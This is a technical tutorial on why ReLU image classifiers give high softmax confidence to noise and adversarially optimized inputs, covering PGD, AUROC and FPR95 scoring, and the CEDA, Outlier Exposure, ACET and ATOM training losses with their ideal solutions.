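# Training ReLU classifiers for low confidence on noise and adversarially optimized inputs

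## Softmax confidence, ReLU networks and unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. A classifier of handwritten digits divides a total probability of 1 among ten classes for every picture, and none of those classes means "not a digit". Given random pixels, it does the same arithmetic as for a scan of a handwritten 7 and often assigns nearly all of the probability to one digit.

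The effect is easy to reproduce. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, with each pixel drawn independently from a normal distribution, to a network trained on MNIST, the standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network assigned more than half of the probability to a single digit on 98.35% of the images, and in those cases the digit's average probability was 92.8%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports a similar test on a different digit network, where the top probability averaged 91% on Gaussian noise and 83% on uniform noise, in which every pixel value is equally likely.

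Much of the work on this problem goes back to Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They used evolutionary search, which makes random changes to an image and keeps those that raise the network's top probability. This produced pictures that look like static or abstract patterns to a person but that a digit classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. They then retrained the classifier with such pictures as an eleventh class, but after fifteen rounds of this the search still found new ones.

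Another remedy, low-confidence training, keeps the network's architecture but penalizes confident predictions on chosen inputs that belong to none of the classes. These inputs can be noise, unrelated photographs, or inputs that an optimizer has altered to make the network as confident as possible.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes outputs $K$ numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one for each class. A logit can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

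$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{e^{f_1(x)} + \dots + e^{f_K(x)}}$$

Confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Its minimum is $1/K$ (0.1 for ten digits). It reaches this minimum only when all the logits are equal, which gives the uniform prediction.

If nine of ten logits are 0 and the tenth is 2, the confidence is $e^2/(e^2+9)$, or 0.45. Raising the tenth logit to 5 gives a confidence of 0.94, and raising it to 10 gives 0.9996. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of the problem to this exponential, which turns modest gaps between logits into near-certainty. Adding 100 to all ten logits doesn't change the confidence, because $e^{100}$ cancels. Confidence therefore depends only on how far the leading logit is above the others, and an input that resembles no digit can still produce a large gap.

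Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x)$ for an image $x$ with correct class $y$, averaged over the training images. A probability of 0.1 on the correct class gives a loss of 2.30 and a probability of 0.94 gives 0.06, so training widens the gap between the correct logit and the others on the training images. The loss has no term for other inputs, so their logits depend on how the learned function happens to extend beyond the training images.

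### Why a ReLU network is piecewise affine

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes $\max\{0, t\}$, so it keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a vector of offsets (an affine map), then applies the ReLU to every entry.

A ReLU multiplies its input by 1 when the unit is on (positive input) and by 0 when it is off, so the network computes a single affine map $f(x) = Vx + a$ on all inputs that share the same pattern of on and off hidden units. Given the pattern in the layers below, the condition that a unit is on is a linear inequality in $x$. The inputs that share a pattern therefore form an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit, which is a polytope. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so there are finitely many polytopes.

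Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, point out that image networks built from the usual parts are also continuous piecewise linear functions. A convolution is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the others repeat. A residual connection adds the input of a block to its output, and the sum of two affine maps is affine. Average pooling is linear. Max pooling takes the largest of a few entries, which is affine wherever the same entry is largest, so it only adds more flat boundaries between the affine regions. Conversely, Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, prove that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some ReLU network.

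A classifier with a single number $x$ as its input illustrates this. It has two classes, A and B, and two hidden units, $\max\{0, x\}$ and $\max\{0, x-1\}$. The logit of B is always 0, and the logit of A is $2\max\{0, x\} - 3\max\{0, x-1\}$. The logit of A is therefore 0 for all negative $x$, rises to a peak of 2 at $x = 1$, and falls with slope $-1$ for all larger $x$. Its graph has three straight pieces joined at two bends, one from each hidden unit.

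Suppose the training points of class A lie around $x = 1$ and those of class B around $x = 5$. The classifier labels both correctly with a confidence of 0.88. At $x = 20$, where there are no data, the logit of A is $-17$ and the probability of B is within one part in ten million of 1. A third unit that switches on at $x = 8$ would add a bend and a fourth piece, but the last piece would still be straight and extend forever. The classifier behaves better on the left, where every unit is off, so both logits are flat and the confidence stays at 0.5 however far $x$ goes. This requires the two slopes to be exactly equal. Hein and colleagues prove that if no two classes have identical slopes in any region, confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray from the origin.

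A ReLU network has more freedom to change slope near the data than far from it. Arora and colleagues show that a network with one input and a single hidden layer needs at least $p-1$ units to make $p$ linear pieces, so 30 units give at most 31. The same 30 units arranged in three layers of ten can make 1,000. An extra training term can therefore adjust many pieces in the region where it applies, and only the outermost pieces extend to infinity.

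Goodfellow and colleagues found the same piecewise linear behavior in a trained network when they moved an MNIST image of a 4 along one fixed direction and plotted the ten logits. The wrong answers held over long stretches, and the predictions grew more extreme with distance. Their network used maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several linear functions, so it is also piecewise affine. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network used GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and was about as confident on noise, which suggests that this overconfidence does not require exact piecewise linearity.

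Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a valid image cannot move indefinitely far through an unbounded linear region, and a result about confidence at infinity does not determine confidence within that range. About half of the pixel values in the Gaussian noise used by Goodfellow and colleagues were negative, so the noise was not a valid image. Researchers therefore have to measure separately whether a network is confident on noise with valid pixel values.

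### The epsilon-ball, PGD and adversarial training

One way to measure a classifier's confidence on unfamiliar inputs is to search a neighbourhood for the input on which it is most confident. The usual neighbourhood is the epsilon-ball, which contains all inputs in which no pixel differs from a given input by more than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.3$ and pixel values scaled to $[0, 1]$, each pixel can change by up to about 77 of the 255 steps on the grey scale.

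Small changes add up because an image has many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this with a single linear unit that has $n$ weights of average size $m$. If each pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the output rises by $\epsilon m n$. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with $m = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the rise is 7.8. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, and all the weights have the same size, the changes mostly cancel and the output typically shifts by about 0.3. Randomly sampling points near an image is therefore a very poor way to find adversarial inputs.

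Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the gradient to search for adversarial inputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established its standard form.

1. Start at the given input, or at a random point in its epsilon-ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel the direction that raises the loss.
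3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Set any pixel that has left the epsilon-ball back to its edge (this is the projection), and any pixel outside the range of valid values back to the nearest valid one.
5. Repeat from step 2, and possibly run the whole search again from other starting points and keep the worst result.

With a single step of size $\epsilon$, this is the older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Hein and colleagues use $\epsilon = 0.3$. During training they take 40 steps of 0.0075, just enough to change a pixel by $\epsilon$, and during testing they take 200 steps.

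PGD may not find the worst point in the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as a sign that other methods using only gradients will not find much worse points, but granted that isolated ones may exist. Low confidence after PGD is therefore evidence, but not proof, that confidence is low throughout the ball.

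Ordinary adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images it runs PGD against the current weights, keeps the original labels, and updates the weights on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\delta$ for the change to the image. The gains can be large. Training against their one-step attack brought the error rate of the digit network of Goodfellow and colleagues on attacked images down from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size during training left it at 86% to 90%. But when the adversarially trained network did make a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The training asks for the right label around real images. It does not ask for doubt anywhere.

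Adversarial examples and adversarial noise differ in their starting point. An adversarial example starts from a real image, say a 7, and the attacker looks for a change that makes the classifier give another label. A person still sees a 7, so 7 is the correct label throughout the ball of allowed changes. Adversarial noise starts from a noise image, which has no correct label. The attacker looks for high confidence in any class, and the correct output throughout the ball is the uniform prediction. Both attacks use PGD but maximize different quantities. Nguyen and colleagues evolved their images without limiting them to a ball, so the images could move any distance from their starting points.

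Hein and colleagues measured how much the attack raises confidence on noise. Half of their noise images were training images with the pixels shuffled and half were uniform noise, all then blurred and stretched back to full contrast within the valid pixel range. An ordinarily trained ReLU network for MNIST had an average confidence of 0.463 on this noise, far below the 91% in the earlier experiment, so the result depends substantially on the choice of noise and network. After PGD with $\epsilon = 0.3$, the average was 1.000, which shows that a network can have moderate confidence on noise and still be completely confident on inputs a short distance away. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 0.825 to 1.000.

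### Scoring a confidence threshold

If outliers get lower confidence than real data, a detector can accept every input above a confidence threshold and flag the rest. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this as a baseline, and it is still in use. Inputs are called out-of-distribution if they belong to none of the classes or come from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution if they are of the kind the classifier has learned to sort. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists nine methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Four of them score an input by its largest softmax probability, and one of those four rescales the logits first.

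The simplest measure is the mean maximal confidence, the average confidence over a set of test inputs. On outliers it should be close to $1/K$ for $K$ classes, so 0.1 for ten classes and 0.01 for a hundred. It is a poor guide to whether a confidence threshold would separate outliers from normal inputs. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment with ten digit classes, uniform noise received an average confidence of 83%, far above the ideal 10%, but real digits received even higher confidence and a threshold separated the two almost perfectly.

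AUROC measures how well confidence separates in-distribution inputs from outliers. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of outliers accepted as the confidence threshold varies. This equals the probability that a random in-distribution input gets higher confidence than a random outlier. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every outlier gets higher confidence than every in-distribution input. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an AUROC of 0.99 for uniform noise. The weakness of AUROC is that it depends only on the order of the confidences, so a classifier can score well while giving noise 83% confidence.

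Adversarial AUROC is the AUROC computed after an attack has raised the network's confidence on each outlier by perturbing it within an epsilon-ball. Hein and colleagues' ordinarily trained MNIST network had an AUROC of 0.998 on noise and 0.031 on adversarial noise. A weak attack doesn't raise the confidence on some outliers as far as possible, so the reported adversarial AUROC is only an upper bound on the true value.

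FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives 95% true positives, but its meaning depends on which class is positive. Hein and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers that the classifier accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers.

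FPR95 can differ greatly between the two definitions. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.99 to 90% of its in-distribution images, 0.60 to the other 10%, and 0.70 to every outlier. Accepting 95% of the in-distribution images requires a threshold below 0.60, which also accepts every outlier, so FPR95 as Hein and colleagues define it is 100%. A threshold of 0.70 flags every outlier, along with the 10% of in-distribution images that have a confidence of 0.60, so FPR95 as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich define it is 10%. AUROC is 0.90 under both definitions, because swapping the positive class also reverses the order of the scores.

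## The training losses that ask for low confidence on outliers

Low-confidence training adds a second term, a penalty for confidence on the outliers used in training, to the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Hein and colleagues write the total as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\text{out}}}\big[L_{\text{out}}(z)\big]$$

The first part is the average cross-entropy over $N$ labelled images. In the second part, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the distribution of outliers, $L_{\text{out}}(z)$ is the penalty on an outlier $z$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The methods differ mainly in the penalty, the source of the outliers, and whether an attack alters the outliers first.

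Hein and colleagues sample noise images as outliers, so they don't have to guess which unfamiliar inputs the classifier will meet. They call this confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). At about the same time, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Outlier Exposure (OE), which takes the outliers from a large collection of real data, such as photographs from the web.

The two groups also use $\lambda$ slightly differently. In CEDA, Hein and colleagues add $\lambda B$ noise images to each training batch for every $B$ labelled images, so $\lambda = 1$ makes half of the batch noise. Hendrycks and colleagues use $\lambda$ as a weight on the average penalty. They chose 0.5 for images and 1 for text, using validation outliers separate from the test outliers, so that classification accuracy hardly changed. They also apply the penalty while briefly fine-tuning a trained classifier, although they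 report that using it from the start can work better.

### The CEDA and OE penalties

The CEDA penalty is the largest log-probability, which is the logarithm of the confidence:

$$L_{\text{CEDA}}(z) = \max_{k} \log p_k(z)$$

With ten classes, the penalty ranges from $\log 0.1 = -2.30$ at the uniform prediction to 0 at full confidence. The negative values are harmless because the penalty only has to decrease as confidence decreases.

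The OE penalty is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the classifier's output:

$$L_{\text{OE}}(z) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z)$$

The outlier loss used by Hendrycks and colleagues is the average of the $K$ cross-entropy losses obtained by treating each class in turn as the outlier's correct label. They took it from Lee and colleagues, who had applied it to images from a generative network. The loss is smallest at the uniform prediction, where it equals $\log K$ (2.30 for ten classes), and it has no upper limit, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. When some classes are much more common than others, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest replacing the $1/K$ target with the class frequencies, which are the prediction one would make without looking at the image.

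Outlier Exposure also applies to detectors that do not use the softmax confidence. For a network with a separate output $b(z)$ between 0 and 1 that estimates its own confidence, Hendrycks and colleagues add the penalty $0.5 \log b(z)$. For models that estimate how probable an image is, they use a ranking loss that pushes the log-probability of an outlier below that of a normal image by a margin.

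The softmax penalties of CEDA and OE have the same minimum but different gradients. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives one class the confidence in the first column below and splits the remaining probability equally among the other nine. The last two columns give the derivative of each penalty with respect to that class's logit, which measures how strongly training pushes the logit down.

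| Confidence on the outlier | CEDA penalty | OE penalty | CEDA derivative | OE derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0.10 | −2.30 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 2.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 6.12 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.9999 | −0.0001 | 10.27 | 0.0001 | 0.90 |

For a confidence $c$, the derivative is $1 - c$ for CEDA and $c - 1/K$ for OE. The OE penalty therefore acts most strongly on the outliers with the highest confidence. The CEDA penalty has little effect on those outliers and acts most strongly on ones whose predictions are already close to uniform.

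This may explain why Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, found the largest log-probability harder to optimize than the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. They still consider the difference small, because the same prediction minimizes both penalties. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, also call the difference "typically minor in practice".

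### Adversarial confidence enhancing training

Both penalties lower the confidence at the sampled outliers, and a network can still be confident a short distance away from them. Hein and colleagues feared that sampling alone might need too many noise images to bring confidence down over the whole region that the noise comes from. Their second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), therefore applies the CEDA penalty at the most confident input in the epsilon-ball around each outlier:

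$$L_{\text{ACET}}(z) = \max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\max_{k}\log p_k(u)$$

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so ACET approximates it with PGD. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of $B$ labelled images and $\lambda B$ noise images.
2. For each noise image $z$, run PGD from $z$ with the current weights, following the gradient of the log-confidence instead of the gradient of the classification loss.
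3. From all the points visited, keep the one with the highest confidence, $u$. It need not be the last one, because steps of a fixed size can overshoot a peak.
4. Compute the cross-entropy on the labelled images and add $\lambda$ times the average log-confidence on the points $u$.
5. Treat the points $u$ as fixed inputs, compute the gradient of this total with respect to the weights, and take one gradient step that lowers it.

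Step 2 uses gradients to change the pixels so that confidence rises, and step 5 uses gradients to update the weights so that it falls. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, this procedure leaves the labelled images unaltered. CCAT, a later method, adversarially perturbs the labelled images and trains toward uniform predictions on the altered copies.

The confidence that PGD finds lies between the confidence at $z$ and the true maximum over the ball. On the same noise image, ACET therefore penalizes a confidence at least as high as the one CEDA penalizes. But each weight update responds only to the points PGD finds, so it does not target confident points that PGD misses.

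If the ball around an outlier contained a real digit, the search could end at that digit, and the penalty would then lower the confidence that the cross-entropy term raises. Hein and colleagues argue that for generic noise the probability of this is close to zero. Their argument does not necessarily hold when the outliers are real photographs, since some of them may resemble the training classes.

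Augustin and colleagues nevertheless run ACET with real images, and they replace the CEDA penalty with the OE penalty while keeping the name. They also measure distance by the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. For small colour photographs, which have 3,072 pixel values each, they use a radius of 1, which allows a change of about 0.018 in every value at once. An epsilon-ball with $\epsilon = 0.3$ extends to an $\ell_2$ distance of 16.6. Their full method, RATIO, adds ordinary adversarial training on the labelled images.

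Changing the penalty also changes which inputs the attack finds. Suppose PGD can reach two inputs. On the first, the classifier gives five classes a probability of 0.1998 each and the other five 0.0002 each, so the confidence is 0.20 and the OE penalty is 5.06. On the second, one class has a probability of 0.9 and the rest share 0.1, so the OE penalty is 4.06. An attack that maximizes the OE penalty selects the first input, although the second is the one that would get past a confidence threshold. The CEDA penalty avoids this problem because it ranks inputs by confidence.

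### The ideal solution for the OE penalty

The predictions that the OE loss favours at a given input can be calculated by assuming unlimited training data and a network that can output any probabilities at any input. The prediction at one input then does not restrict the prediction at another, so minimising the loss means minimising each input's contribution separately.

Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of the labelled data at an input $x$, which measures how often images like $x$ occur among them, and let $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the density of the outliers. Let $p(k\mid x)$ be the true probability of class $k$ for a labelled image at $x$, and let $q_1,\dots,q_K$ be the classifier's output there. The contribution of $x$ to the loss is

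$$-p_{\text{in}}(x)\sum_k p(k\mid x)\log q_k \;-\; \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log q_k \;=\; -\sum_k w_k \log q_k$$

$$\text{with}\quad w_k = p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k\mid x) + \frac{\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}$$

A small increase in $q_k$ lowers this sum at the rate $w_k/q_k$. At the minimum the rate must be the same for every class, since otherwise shifting some probability to a class with a higher rate would lower the loss further. The $q_k$ are therefore proportional to the $w_k$, and because they add up to 1,

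$$q_k = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k\mid x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove this result in slightly different notation in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The ideal prediction is a weighted average of the true class probabilities and the uniform prediction, with weights that depend on how common labelled data and outliers are at $x$.

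For example, suppose there are ten classes, $\lambda = 1$, and an input's label would be certain if the input came from the labelled data. If labelled data and outliers are equally dense at that input, the correct class gets probability $(1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55$ and the other nine get 0.05 each. If the outliers are nine times as dense, the correct class gets $(1 + 0.9)/10 = 0.19$ and the others get 0.09 each.

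Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, derive the same blend from a probabilistic model in which every outlier has a label drawn at random from the $K$ classes. Ordinary cross-entropy training on outliers with random labels would give the OE loss on average, and the OE penalty only removes the randomness by averaging over all the labels at once. The blend is then what a classifier should ideally predict, the true probability of each label given the input. For example, where half of the examples are sevens and half have random digit labels, the correct prediction for "seven" is 0.55.

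In this view, $\lambda$ is the ratio of outliers to in-distribution inputs that the classifier should expect. Setting $\lambda = 1$ therefore means that half of all inputs are outliers, which is pessimistic for many uses. With $\lambda = 0.1$, or one outlier for every ten normal inputs, the confidence at equal densities rises from 0.55 to 0.92. Meinke and Hein remark that one should in principle choose $\lambda$ by considering how harmful overconfident predictions would be, but they set it to 1 in their experiments.

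An OE classifier outputs only the blended probabilities, so changing $\lambda$ generally requires retraining. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this by using one network to estimate the class probabilities and another to estimate the probability that the input is in-distribution. If the second network is accurate, moving from equal numbers of outliers and normal inputs to one outlier for every ten normal inputs only requires adding $\log 10 = 2.30$ to its output logit.

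### The CEDA penalty as a switch

The solution for the CEDA penalty has a different form. The following derivation applies the same argument at a single input. It is an original calculation, not a result from these papers.

Write $a = p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $b = \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)$, and suppose that the label $y$ is certain. The contribution of $x$ to the loss is

$$-a\log q_y + b\,\max_k \log q_k$$

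Let $c$ be the confidence, the largest of the $q_k$. For any fixed $c$ the second term is fixed too, and the first term is smallest when the correct class has that largest probability, so $q_y = c$. The contribution then becomes

$$(b-a)\log c, \qquad \tfrac{1}{K}\le c\le 1$$

If $a > b$, the loss falls as $c$ grows, so the minimum is at $c = 1$. If $a < b$, the loss grows with $c$, so the minimum is at the uniform prediction, where $c = 1/K$. If $a = b$, every confidence from $1/K$ to 1 gives the same loss. The ideal classifier is therefore fully confident wherever $p_{\text{in}}$ exceeds $\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}$ and uniform wherever $p_{\text{in}}$ is lower.

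With ten classes, $\lambda = 1$ and a certain label, the two ideal confidences compare as follows.

| Outlier density divided by labelled-data density | Ideal confidence, OE penalty | Ideal confidence, CEDA penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/9 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.55 | anything from 0.10 to 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The jump is this sharp only when the label is certain. Suppose the leading class has true probability 0.9 and the other nine share the remaining 0.1 equally. The same minimization then gives a confidence of 0.80 when $b = a/2$, and the confidence falls to 0.10 once $b$ is about $0.89a$. The OE penalty gives 0.63 when $b = a/2$.

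A ReLU network is continuous, so it can only approximate a jump with a steep slope. The difference between the penalties also matters only where labelled data and outliers mix. Handwritten digits and pixel noise rarely look alike, so almost every training input belongs at the top or bottom of the table, where the two penalties agree. This fits reports that the choice makes little difference in practice. It could matter more with a large collection of web photographs, where some of the supposed outliers may show objects from the classifier's own classes. On such inputs, the OE penalty lowers the ideal confidence in proportion to how common the outliers are, while the CEDA penalty does not change it until the outliers outweigh the labelled data.

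ACET has no such formula for the ideal prediction at a single input, because its maximum depends jointly on all the points in a ball. But if none of the balls contains a labelled image, the ideal classifier gives uniform predictions throughout every ball and its normal predictions on the labelled data.

### Inputs that neither distribution covers

The formula for the OE penalty divides by $p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)$. Where both densities are zero, the formula becomes 0/0, and $x$ contributes nothing to the loss whatever the classifier predicts. The same holds for the CEDA penalty. A classifier can therefore be 99.99% confident at such an input and still reach the lowest possible loss.

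In the 2022 paper, Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend choosing outliers whose distribution covers all valid images, so that the ideal prediction is defined for every image. Uniform pixel noise meets this condition because its density is 1 at every valid image. The noise that Hein and colleagues use does not quite meet it, because they stretch each noise image to full contrast. Each one therefore contains a pixel at 0 and one at 1, and a flat grey image has density zero. Photographs do not meet the condition either, because they cover only a small part of the possible images.

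Even if a noise distribution covers the range in theory, samples from it will not cover it in practice. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the chance that an image of uniform noise falls inside the epsilon-ball of radius 0.3 around a given image is at most $0.6^{784}$, or about $10^{-174}$, and sampled noise will practically never land near a handwritten letter.

The ideal classifier trained against uniform noise would still have low confidence on letters, since there the noise has density 1 and digits are extremely rare. A real classifier is trained on neither letters nor anything close to them, so its confidence on letters depends on how the network extends what it learned from digits and noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that their results describe ideal solutions, that training may approach these arbitrarily slowly, and that each method can have its own biases.

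Even the two-class classifier on a line from the previous section, with training data around $x = 1$ and $x = 5$, can have low confidence on the outliers and high confidence far from the data. Suppose the outliers lie between 8 and 12, and that after training the logit of class A is 0 at $x = 8$ and rises from there with a slope of 0.01, while the logit of B stays at 0. At $x = 12$ the confidence is 0.51, and the OE penalty is within about 0.0002 of its minimum, so changing the slope would barely reduce it. At $x = 1{,}008$ the logit has risen to 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. An attack within a small ball around each outlier would not reveal the problem either, because the confidence barely changes over such short distances.

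### An extra class and other equivalent formulations

Instead of asking for a uniform prediction, one can give the classifier an extra output for "none of these". Nguyen and colleagues did this with their evolved pictures. The classifier then has $K+1$ logits, and the training loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\text{out}}}\big[-\log p_{K+1}(z)\big]$$

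By the same derivation as before, the ideal classifier gives class $k$ probability $s\,p(k\mid x)$ and the extra class $1 - s$, where $s = p_{\text{in}}(x)/(p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x))$ is the probability that $x$ is in-distribution. When the two densities are equal, $\lambda = 1$ and the label is certain, the correct digit and the extra class each get 0.5. Splitting the extra class's 0.5 equally among the ten digits gives the correct digit 0.55 and every other digit 0.05, which is the OE prediction. The OE classifier thus contains the same information in compressed form, because it spreads the probability of being an outlier over the regular classes.

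*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) combines the extra class with an attack on the outliers. PGD searches the epsilon-ball around an outlier for the input with the lowest probability for the extra class, and training raises that probability. The method attacks half of the outliers in each batch and leaves the rest unaltered, so that the classifier also learns from ordinary outliers. At test time, the detector flags an input if the probability of the extra class reaches a threshold, and otherwise reports the most probable of the $K$ regular classes.

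Chen and colleagues also change which outliers the classifier sees. Before each pass through the training data, they draw 400,000 candidates from a large image collection and sort them from lowest to highest by the probability that the current network gives to the extra class. They then train on 100,000 consecutive candidates from this list. For CIFAR-10 they start just after the lowest eighth, so the network trains mostly on outliers that it still tends to mistake for real classes. In the formulas above, this selection shifts $p_{\text{out}}$ toward the boundary with the labelled data and away from easy outliers.

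The 2022 paper of Bitterwolf and colleagues shows that many methods which train on outliers estimate the same two quantities, namely the probability $s$ that an input is in-distribution and the class probabilities $p(k\mid x)$. They compare the methods by the order in which their ideal solutions rank inputs, since AUROC and the false positive rate at a fixed true positive rate depend only on that order. With $m$ for the largest of the class probabilities, they distinguish three scores:

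- $s_1 = s$, the score of a classifier trained only to tell labelled data from outliers. The probability of not being in the extra class gives the same score.
- $s_2 = s\,m$, the largest probability among the regular classes of a network with an extra class.
- $s_3 = s\,(m - 1/K) + 1/K$, the confidence of an OE classifier.

If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, $s_1$ is the best possible score. The scores $s_2$ and $s_3$ also depend on how certain the class is, which can help when the test outliers are new. Their formulas are almost the same, but they can rank inputs differently. Suppose one image lies where outliers and digits are equally dense, and its class would be certain if it were a digit ($s = 0.5$, $m = 1$). Another comes from a region without outliers but is almost equally likely to be either of two digits ($s = 1$, $m = 0.52$). The score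 $s_2$ is 0.50 for the first image and 0.52 for the second, so it ranks the ambiguous digit higher. The score $s_3$ is 0.55 for the first and 0.52 for the second, so it ranks the possible outlier higher.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give an extreme example in which a classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. The national side identifies the country, but the common side is the same in every country, so the correct prediction for it is uniform. If photographs of poker chips serve as training outliers, an ideal OE classifier also gives them the uniform prediction, so no threshold on its output can separate poker chips from the common side of a coin. A classifier with an extra class for outliers can separate them because it puts the chips in that class.

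In practice the methods differed little. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier with each method, using the same architecture and schedule, and averaged the results over five combinations of training classes and outliers. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, the OE classifier also accepted 19.5% of the test outliers. The classifier with an extra class accepted 19.3% to 19.6%, depending on the score. An ordinary classifier accepted 60.8%. When the test outliers are unknown, they recommend $s_2$ as the safest choice, with either an extra class or a second output that separates labelled data from outliers. They leave open whether $s_2$ has failure cases.

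## What can be proved near the training points and far from them

The ideal predictions in the previous section assume a classifier that can output any probabilities at any input. A ReLU network is more constrained, because its logits are a single affine function of the input within each polytope. Hein and colleagues use this to prove that confidence approaches 1 far from the data for almost every such network, whatever its training loss. Close to a training outlier, an inequality limits how quickly confidence can rise, but it depends on a quantity that CEDA, OE and ACET never compute.

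### Why confidence tends to 1 far from the data

The theorem concerns rays. A ray starts at the origin, the input whose pixels are all 0, and runs through an input $x$ and on through $\beta x$ for ever larger $\beta$. On polytope $l$ the network computes $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, and row $k$ of $V^l$ holds the slopes of logit $k$, one for each pixel. Hein and colleagues assume that no $V^l$ contains two identical rows. Then for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ with

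$$\lim_{\beta\to\infty} p_k(\beta x) = 1$$

The words "almost every" allow exceptions, but a randomly drawn $x$ has probability zero of being one.

The proof begins with the fact that polytopes are convex. A ray that leaves a polytope can't return to it, because the segment between any two points in a polytope lies entirely inside it. Since there are finitely many polytopes, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, a single affine map gives the logits.

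Let $v_1,\dots,v_K$ be the rows of the linear part in that last polytope and $a_1,\dots,a_K$ the offsets. Along the ray, logit $k$ equals $\beta s_k + a_k$, a straight line in $\beta$ with slope $s_k = \langle v_k, x\rangle$. Two classes $j$ and $k$ have equal slopes only if $\langle v_j - v_k, x\rangle = 0$. Because the rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of classes and finitely many polytopes, so the union of these hyperplanes also has zero volume. For every other $x$, one class $k^*$ has the largest slope.

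The confidence in that class is

$$p_{k^*}(\beta x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k^*} e^{-\beta(s_{k^*}-s_j)\,+\,a_j-a_{k^*}}}$$

Every difference $s_{k^*}-s_j$ is positive, so as $\beta$ grows, every exponent goes to minus infinity, the sum vanishes, and the confidence tends to 1. The offsets only affect how soon this happens.

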